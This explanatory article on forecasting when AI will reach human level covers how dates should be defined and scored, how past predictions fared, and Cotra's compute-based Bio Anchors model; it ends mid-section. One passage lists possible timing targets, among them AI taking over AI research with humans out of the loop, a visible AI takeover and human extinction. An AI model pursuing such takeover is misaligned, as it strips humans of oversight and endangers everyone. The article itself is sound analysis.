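# Predicting when AI will match or surpass humans: how dates should be argued and how they are received

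## What does a predicted arrival date claim?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually human level or beyond. People have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s. Today researchers, company executives, investors and professional forecasters make them, and the question has become a matter of government policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for the American policy research organisation RAND and found that estimates were moving earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

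Most of these forecasts reach the public as a single year, which leaves out much of the forecast. A forecast should also specify an event, a probability, usually a condition or two, and some way of telling afterwards whether the forecaster was right. The year alone doesn't show whether two forecasters agree, because they may name different years while holding the same view of the technology, or use the same year to talk about different things.

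### The event

"Human-level AI" is the oldest and loosest name for the target. The usual term now is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work about as well as humans. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that breadth and skill both come in degrees, so any line is arbitrary, though the human level is a natural place to draw one. The definition also doesn't specify which humans. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher François Chollet wants a system that can efficiently learn skills outside its training data, and a machine could fail at that while doing a great deal of paid work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, splits intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning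 and memory, and adapts psychologists' tests for people. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

These differences used to matter less. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, argues that if machines had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, they turned out to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so they may meet one definition years before the next. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims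 of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

Some forecasters have therefore moved to narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", uses an ordered series of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the wording for the coding milestone, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) for the research and expert-work milestones, and *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) for superintelligence.

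| Milestone | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work |
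| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AC and SAR are both defined by a hypothetical choice. AC can arrive without a company dismissing anyone, so there may be no public event to mark it. Both definitions also compare AI alone with humans alone, so a company that has reached AC could still get better work from engineers who use AI than from AI by itself.

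A date for one milestone does not carry over to another. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's even-odds date for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. Repeating that as "AGI in 2028" turns a claim about programming into one about all cognitive work. Even specialists use these terms loosely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) refers to a "superintelligence" that might automate AI research, but such a system is only a SAR on the AI Futures Project's ladder, two rungs below superintelligence.

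The same essay, from a newsletter that follows the field closely, has a useful list of what people may be timing when they talk about timelines:

1. the development of an AI system with particular capabilities
2. some impact in the physical world
3. the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events
4. the takeover of AI research by AI, with humans out of the loop in practice
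5. a visible takeover, with AI systems clearly in charge
6. the death of every human being

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks there are good reasons to care about all six, but they differ in more than date. Many people who expect the capability within years expect the deaths never to happen, so they have no timeline in the ordinary sense for the last item. Mowshowitz also concedes that loss of control would probably be gradual rather than happen at a single moment, and he treats the point of no return as a convenient marker.

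Sarma and colleagues draw a coarser distinction that explains much of the disagreement between computer scientists and economists. They separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these stages can be long. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the old lags may not hold. Even so, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

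### The probability

Even when the event is clearly defined, a forecaster who says "2027" usually thinks 2026 and 2031 are possible too. A carefully considered forecast is a probability distribution, which gives a share of the total probability to each possible year and perhaps some to "never". The median is the date with even odds of arrival before and after it. The mode is the single most likely date. The mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability. The tails are the very early and very late dates that the forecaster thinks unlikely but does not rule out.

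On a symmetrical bell curve, the mode, median and mean fall on the same date. Distributions of waiting times are rarely symmetrical, because an event that has not yet happened cannot arrive before today but may be decades away. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median wait and sigma (σ), a measure of spread, fully determine this distribution.

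A hypothetical forecaster in April 2025 expects some milestone after a median wait of 4 years, with σ = 0.8. This spread is wide, with about two thirds of the probability between 1.8 and 8.9 years. The standard formulas then give these dates.

| Summary | Calculation | Wait in years | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | 4 × e^(−σ²) = 4 × e^(−0.64) | 2.1 | May 2027 |
| Median | 4 | 4.0 | April 2029 |
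| Mean | 4 × e^(σ²/2) = 4 × e^(0.32) | 5.5 | October 2030 |
| 90th percentile | 4 × e^(1.28σ) | 11.2 | May 2036 |

Someone with this one belief could honestly answer "when?" with 2027, 2029 or 2030. The mean is so much later than the mode because of the late tail, which puts a one-in-ten chance on arrival after May 2036.

The end of 2027 is 2.75 years from the start. On the logarithmic scale, it lies (ln 2.75 − ln 4) / 0.8 = −0.47 standard deviations from the median. About 32% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is about 32%. The calendar year 2027 holds only about 17% of the probability, but that is slightly more than any other year. The forecaster can therefore say, without contradiction, that 2027 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably not have arrived when 2027 ends. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*,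 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when "AI 2027" came out, while the mode was still 2027.

These numbers also change as time passes. If the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2027, the forecaster should drop the 32% assigned to the period up to then and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The median then moves eighteen months later, to October 2030, even though the forecaster has learned only that the milestone has not happened yet. A reader who sees only the headline year will think the forecaster has changed position.

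The curve also assumes that arrival is certain eventually. A sceptic might accept its shape but give "never" a 20% chance. That lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 to 26% and moves the median to about the middle of 2030. Much of the disagreement between enthusiasts and sceptics may be about the chance of "never", which a single predicted year doesn't show.

### The condition

Many published dates are conditional. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The SAR forecast gives a probability only for futures without such a slowdown.

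Converting a conditional forecast into a plain one requires a second judgement, about how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of arrival by some date is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of no slowdown is 70%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45. Reporters who drop the condition make the forecaster seem to think arrival by that date is probable, when the forecaster puts the overall chance at 45%.

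A forecast's conditions also affect how it is scored. If governments imposed a pause in early 2027, the absence of SAR at the end of that year would count for little against Lifland's group. That is fair as long as the group said beforehand what a substantial slowdown is, because a vague condition could excuse any miss.

### The score

Resolution criteria are the conditions, written in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. The investor Nathan Benaich and the team at Air Street Capital, for example, end their annual survey of the AI industry with predictions for the next twelve months, which they grade a year later. State of AI Report (2026) requires every prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. By October 2026 they had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

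One of the misses was a forecast from 2025 that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, and that spending on AI-agent advertising would reach $5 billion. AI agents did buy things that year, but neither figure was established, so the team marked the forecast wrong. The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), calls it the most useful forecast of the batch because readers could learn from the miss that these purchases were happening but still on a small scale.

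The last of the nine predictions on the scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." Other predictions on the list include a new rule from Visa or Mastercard on who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase, and a US state law that obliges businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' agents. Anyone could check those against public records. The AGI entry has no definition beside it, and Lee reports that the 2026 edition contains neither a definition nor a reason beyond the speed of recent progress. The 2025 edition, *2025年人工智能现状报告* (Benaich, 2025), acknowledged that AGI has no agreed definition and loosely defined it as machines that could "match" people. Even if that definition still applies, it would not settle a dispute in late 2027 between someone who agrees with Huang and someone who expects another decade of work.

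Lee acknowledges that the entry may be closer to a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than to a measurement, and that any definition of AGI would partly decide the result. A strict definition gives a later date (a panel of experts using a demanding one gave a median of 2050), and under a loose one AGI is already here. Both points are reasonable, but they are reasons to leave the entry off a scorecard. The team itself wrote that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The same standard applies to the critic who says that AGI is "decades away" without defining it any better.

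Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms such as Metaculus have to define "AGI" by criteria that can be checked, which narrows the concept, and a narrower definition is easier to meet. Dates from these platforms are therefore probably earlier than they would be for AGI in the broader sense.

Criteria also make it possible to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If someone gives 30% to each of a hundred events and about thirty occur, that person is well calibrated at 30%. A single event can't show calibration. If the invented forecaster's milestone had arrived in 2026, that would have neither confirmed nor refuted the 32%, since events with a 32% chance happen about a third of the time. The first arrival of AGI is also a single event. Sarma and colleagues conclude that no expert has a track record on that question,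 and that good calibration on short-range questions does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented one. Forecasters can still build a record by predicting the steps leading to AGI. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's group graded the predictions "AI 2027" had made for 2025 and found, among other things, that AI's speed-up of software research was behind the predicted pace.

### Two ways of hearing a date

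The discussion so far treats a date as a technical claim, supported by measured trends and stated mechanisms, with assumptions that others can check and change. Many listeners instead take the date as evidence about which circle the forecaster belongs to, what they have faith in and what they have to sell. Toner offers a mock dictionary entry for "AGI-pilled", insiders' slang for a person who "thinks AI will get really good really soon", and remarks that vagueness is an advantage here. The word describes an outlook, so it doesn't need resolution criteria.

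The cultural reading can be accurate, and it is sensible to remember that Brockman was speaking about a model OpenAI had just released. But this reading cannot show whether the claim is true, because people who have something to sell or share a creed are sometimes right. How much a listener relies on it depends partly on what information the forecaster provides. A reader of Lifland's forecast can dispute the definition of SAR, the assumption about a slowdown or the trend behind the date. "AGI 2027." gives readers nothing similar to dispute, so they have little to judge it by except that Benaich invests in AI companies.

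## How have past predictions of AI's arrival turned out?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the late 1950s, and most dates from the field's first two decades have passed without it. Critics cite these failed predictions as evidence that AI forecasters are too hasty. But since about 2022, most forecasts of what AI could do by a given year have been too conservative. The two records are hard to compare because a date for human-level AI and a forecast of a test score can be wrong in different ways.

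### The early dates in their original wording

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and looked up the best-known early predictions in their original sources. Some were as bold as their reputation, but the most extreme one may have been made up.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. That reading is probably too generous to Simon, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, and people can keep it in some jobs even when machines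 can do all of them. The passage makes Simon's employment forecast more modest, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong. Simon had also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He gave no year, but a generation from 1967 ends in the 1990s, when the problem was still far from solved.

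In 1970, Minsky was quoted making a more extreme forecast. The journalist Brad Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Many of Minsky's colleagues thought this wishful and said they needed 15 years. Minsky denied making the forecast, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald", and one of the robot's builders said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Minsky later said that he had agreed with a colleague that it would take between four and 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. The 1970 forecast probably shouldn't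 be counted among Minsky's predictions, unlike the one from 1967.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at all intellectual activities, within the twentieth century. This was one of the few early forecasts with a probability attached, so this miss alone is weak evidence that he forecast badly, but his other forecasts, for slightly different targets, were also too early. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

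Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is sometimes counted among the failed forecasters too, although his best-known dates are still in the future. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to equal humans within forty years, by 2028. In the book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book came out, he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, by 2038.

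Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than many of their contemporaries. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the time could not produce human-level AI. Muehlhauser had expected to find the argument poor, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

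By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers had become wary of predicting when AI would match humans. Contractors who later searched for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which imitate specialists' decisions in one narrow area.

### The search for a pattern

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave even odds. If a forecaster had given a date only for partial AI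 or for superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. The percentages below are therefore less precise than they may look.

One theory they tested was that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of it. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection by AI Impacts, a research project on advanced AI, also fails to support the theory. If people dated AI to their own deaths, older forecasters would expect shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait is almost zero (r = −0.017).

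Another theory is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough off that nobody will check the forecast during their careers. The predictions fit this theory somewhat better. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert cluster weak evidence, which seems right, since about two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it.

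Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also concluded, mistakenly, that their data showed experts to be indistinguishable from non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column recording how each forecaster arrived at a date. One of the column's eight possible entries was "expert authority", which roughly meant an appeal to an expert's intuition without a model or argument. That label appeared on 62 predictions, exactly the number of supposed experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared as both expert and non-expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could catch it because the data were public. The study is therefore no evidence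 that AI experts know as little about dates as everyone else, though it doesn't show that they know more.

When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual field, the clustering of dates held up better than the comparison between groups of forecasters. He counted the predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers who work specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse".

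AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, added predictions that the collectors had missed, and ended up with 65 in total. All six predictions made before 1980 were for a wait shorter than the median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so the pioneers probably did expect AI unusually soon. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a date in public also tended to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, possibly because those who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it.

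Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who shared mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A member of that futurist circle co-founded the institute that paid for the search. Any pattern in the data may therefore reflect the habits of these groups rather than those of forecasters in general.

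### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a check of 64 resolved AI questions from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress too soon. But in 2022 and 2023 language models improved faster than most experts expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

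Researchers have predicted some AI milestones too late and others too early. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the years in which they expected AI to reach particular milestones with the years in which it did. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, and it still couldn't when the magazine compiled the table.

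*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most recent scoring of past predictions. It covers the 18 months to October 2026 and draws on a survey of researchers and a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The panel included superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. One of the measures is an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do them.

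| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
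| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had predicted faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd's forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may even prove too high.

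Todd traces his early errors to two causes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast progress midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress shows up in test scores. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress will later take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Shannon had described this error in 1963, in the same article in which he called machines smarter than humans a distant prospect. He wrote that people extrapolate along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies, "more often than not, are far too conservative".

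The mathematics forecast was off by about 28 years. Armstrong and Sotala had suggested a reason for such errors in 2012, when they distinguished "grind" from "insight". Forecasters can often estimate how long a result will take if it mainly needs labour and money, but they have much less to go on if it needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave famous open problems in mathematics as examples of the second kind. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that finding new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this kind of progress, in a forecast that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called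 "pure fantasy".

Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off. He suggests reading an executive's "six months" as six to 18 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was not true of the software industry as a whole, although he hadn't specified whose code he meant. Elon Musk made a larger error in April 2024, when he said AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year.

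Todd's scoring has limits. Better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all at once, so the table's six rows are closer to one surprise measured several times than to six separate surprises. The eighteen-month period is also short. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the verdict suits his position, but readers can check most of the forecasts against public figures.

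The same people can also be wrong in both directions. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, asked readers of his website to give probabilities for future developments in AI. In 2025 he found that they had been too sure both that some things would happen and that others would not. People can be poorly calibrated in this way without generally leaning towards early or late dates.

### Why hasty forecasts fail first

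Until human-level AI arrives, a list of failed predictions of its arrival can include only those that were too early. Suppose that in 1965 one person forecast it for 1985 and another for 2065, and that it arrives in 2035. The first forecast would be 50 years too early and the second 30 years too late, but only the first would be on the list between 1985 and 2035.

Until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date for it can fail only by being too early, as all 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection did. A list of such failures can show that particular people were wrong, and it may show that their methods were bad, but it can't show that forecasters in general tend to predict dates that are too early.

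A better test is to look at forecasters who were chosen without regard to their views and whose predictions are old enough to check. The 1972 poll comes closest. About 59% of the respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years, by 2022, and by most definitions they were wrong. The 42% who expected it later have not been proved wrong so far. So the group did tend to expect human-level AI too soon, but much less than the quotations from Simon and Minsky suggest.

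Later surveys have had less time to be proved right or wrong. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. The year 2022 passed without such machines, but the median answer implied a 90% chance of that, so we can infer almost nothing from it about the experts' accuracy.

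The same paper includes a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Events can only prove a "never" wrong. If such machines arrive in the 2030s, about four fifths of the voters will have been too cautious, and it will have taken about 25 years or more to find out.

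Other forecasts remain unscored after their dates have passed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 40% of the tasks people are paid for by 2023, and 60% by 2028. The 2023 forecast can't be scored because there is no agreed measure of how many tasks AI could feasibly do. The 5.7% figure in Todd's scoring is based on the tasks for which people actually use AI. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found that such problems are common in forecasts for ten or more years ahead, which are often too vague to judge, rarely state a degree of confidence, and may concern things that nobody recorded.

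### Benchmarks and arrival dates

The panel's questions avoid most of these problems because each has a numerical answer and a near deadline. But using a forecast of a test score to predict when AGI will arrive requires a theory of how the test relates to the rest of cognitive work. Many early AI researchers had such a theory about chess, believing that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could do little besides play chess.

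Researchers' forecasts for a specific task can move much earlier while their forecasts for human-level AI do not. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers and compares it with a similar survey from 2016. The date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The even-odds date for AI that outperforms people at nearly all paid work moved from 2058 to 2060, although the definition of that milestone had changed slightly. Among 49 researchers who answered both times, the date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group.

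A forecaster can predict much too late a date for a benchmark and still be right about when AGI will arrive, or even predict it too early. FrontierMath scores reached the level Todd expected for 2030 more than three years early. Anyone who makes an AGI forecast three years earlier for that reason is assuming that mathematical ability was what held AGI back.

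## How does a calculation from computing power yield a date?

Forecasters can estimate how much computing power it would take to build human-level AI, which avoids the question of how a benchmark relates to the rest of cognitive work. The best-known attempt is a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. People call it "Bio Anchors" because Cotra based her estimates of the computing power needed on the human brain and evolution. When she shared it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her median date was about 2050. Many forecasters now think that is too late, and because Cotra wrote down each step, they can argue about which one was wrong.

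Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would make economic output double every two and a half years instead of every 25. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, she explained that, as a stand-in for this, she had estimated when somebody could afford to train a single AI model that would have such an effect once many copies of it were at work. The effect could come earlier if several specialised systems achieved it together, or later if developers had the computers but not the training data.

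### The size of the task

Earlier forecasters such as Moravec and Kurzweil compared the speed of the brain with the price of computers, and expected human-level AI once a computer as fast as the brain was cheap. Cotra thought this gave dates that were too early, because a fast computer still needs the right program. Developers today find that program by training a network, which means adjusting its huge number of values, called parameters, over many examples. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

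Cotra's calculation starts with the brain, which has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each one fires about once a second and each firing counts as about one FLOP, the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. Cotra raised the central figure to 10¹⁶ for a machine, because human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. Cameras, for example, are still worse than eyes in several ways.

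A network of that size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, and earlier training runs suggest how many examples it takes to set them. The length of each example, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is harder to estimate. It is how long a model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback almost immediately after predicting the next word, while a program learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes about a thousand times as much computing power.

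Cotra didn't know which horizon human-level work requires, so she used three ranges and added three other comparisons. The table gives the central estimates from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) and the weights from *Biological Anchors* (2022), a walk-through on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
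| Lifetime | About what a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
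| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low. (Epoch AI lists the short and long horizons with their weights the other way round, but the three horizons total 65% either way.)

The lifetime and evolution anchors are simple multiplications. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the roughly 10⁹ seconds of growing up does 10²⁴ FLOP in total, only slightly more than GPT-3's training took. Cotra put the central estimate ten thousand times higher, partly because she thought somebody would already have built transformative AI if it took so little computation. For evolution, Alexander multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, which treats the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm.

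### When somebody could afford it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to be $1 billion in 2025 and then to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The date for each anchor is the first year in which that spending would cover the cost of the training run the anchor requires.

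Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI requires 10¹⁰ times as much computation as anyone can afford today. That gap is 33.2 doublings, since 2 to the power of 33.2 is about 10¹⁰. If affordable computation doubles every year and better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the gap shrinks by 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 doublings a year and closes after 33.2 / 1.4, or about 24 years. If the requirement halves every eight months instead, algorithms contribute 1.5 doublings a year, and the gap closes after 33.2 / 2.5, or about 13 years.

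A forecaster who is unsure about the size of the gap can spread probability over several sizes.

| Gap | Weight | Doublings | Wait if the requirement halves every 2.5 years | Wait if it halves every 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁶ | 30% | 19.9 | 14 years | 8 years |
| 10¹⁰ | 50% | 33.2 | 24 years | 13 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 20% | 53.2 | 38 years | 21 years |

With the same weights, the chance that the gap closes within 15 years is 30% if algorithmic progress is slow and 80% if it is fast. Even a large error in the gap has a fairly small effect on the date. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the forecaster thought, closing the gap takes about ten more doublings, or seven more years at the slower rate. An error in the rate, however, changes every wait in the table.

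### The date and its revision

Epoch AI reports that Cotra's own inputs gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra called the weighting of the anchors the "most subjective and fraught part" of the work. As a check, she gave all six the same weight, and the median hardly moved. But the chance of transformative AI arriving within five or ten years changed a good deal, which matters because Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether it was plausible within 10 to 20 years.

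In August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and raised the chance of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now required less of the first transformative model. She had been imagining a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If human researchers are ten years from building an AI scientist, AI that makes them ten times faster would cut that to one year. Only part of the revision, then, came from new evidence about the speed of progress.

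Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. That is about three doublings, so correcting it would move the date in the invented example by little more than two years. She was more worried about her forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms. She "didn't put very much thought" into these simple trendlines, which left out the possibility that profits from early AI would pay for faster research.

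### Which inputs held

By February 2026 there was enough data to check the trendlines, and Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He used figures from a report card that John Crox had compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Crox was grading Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson had added AI's contribution to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

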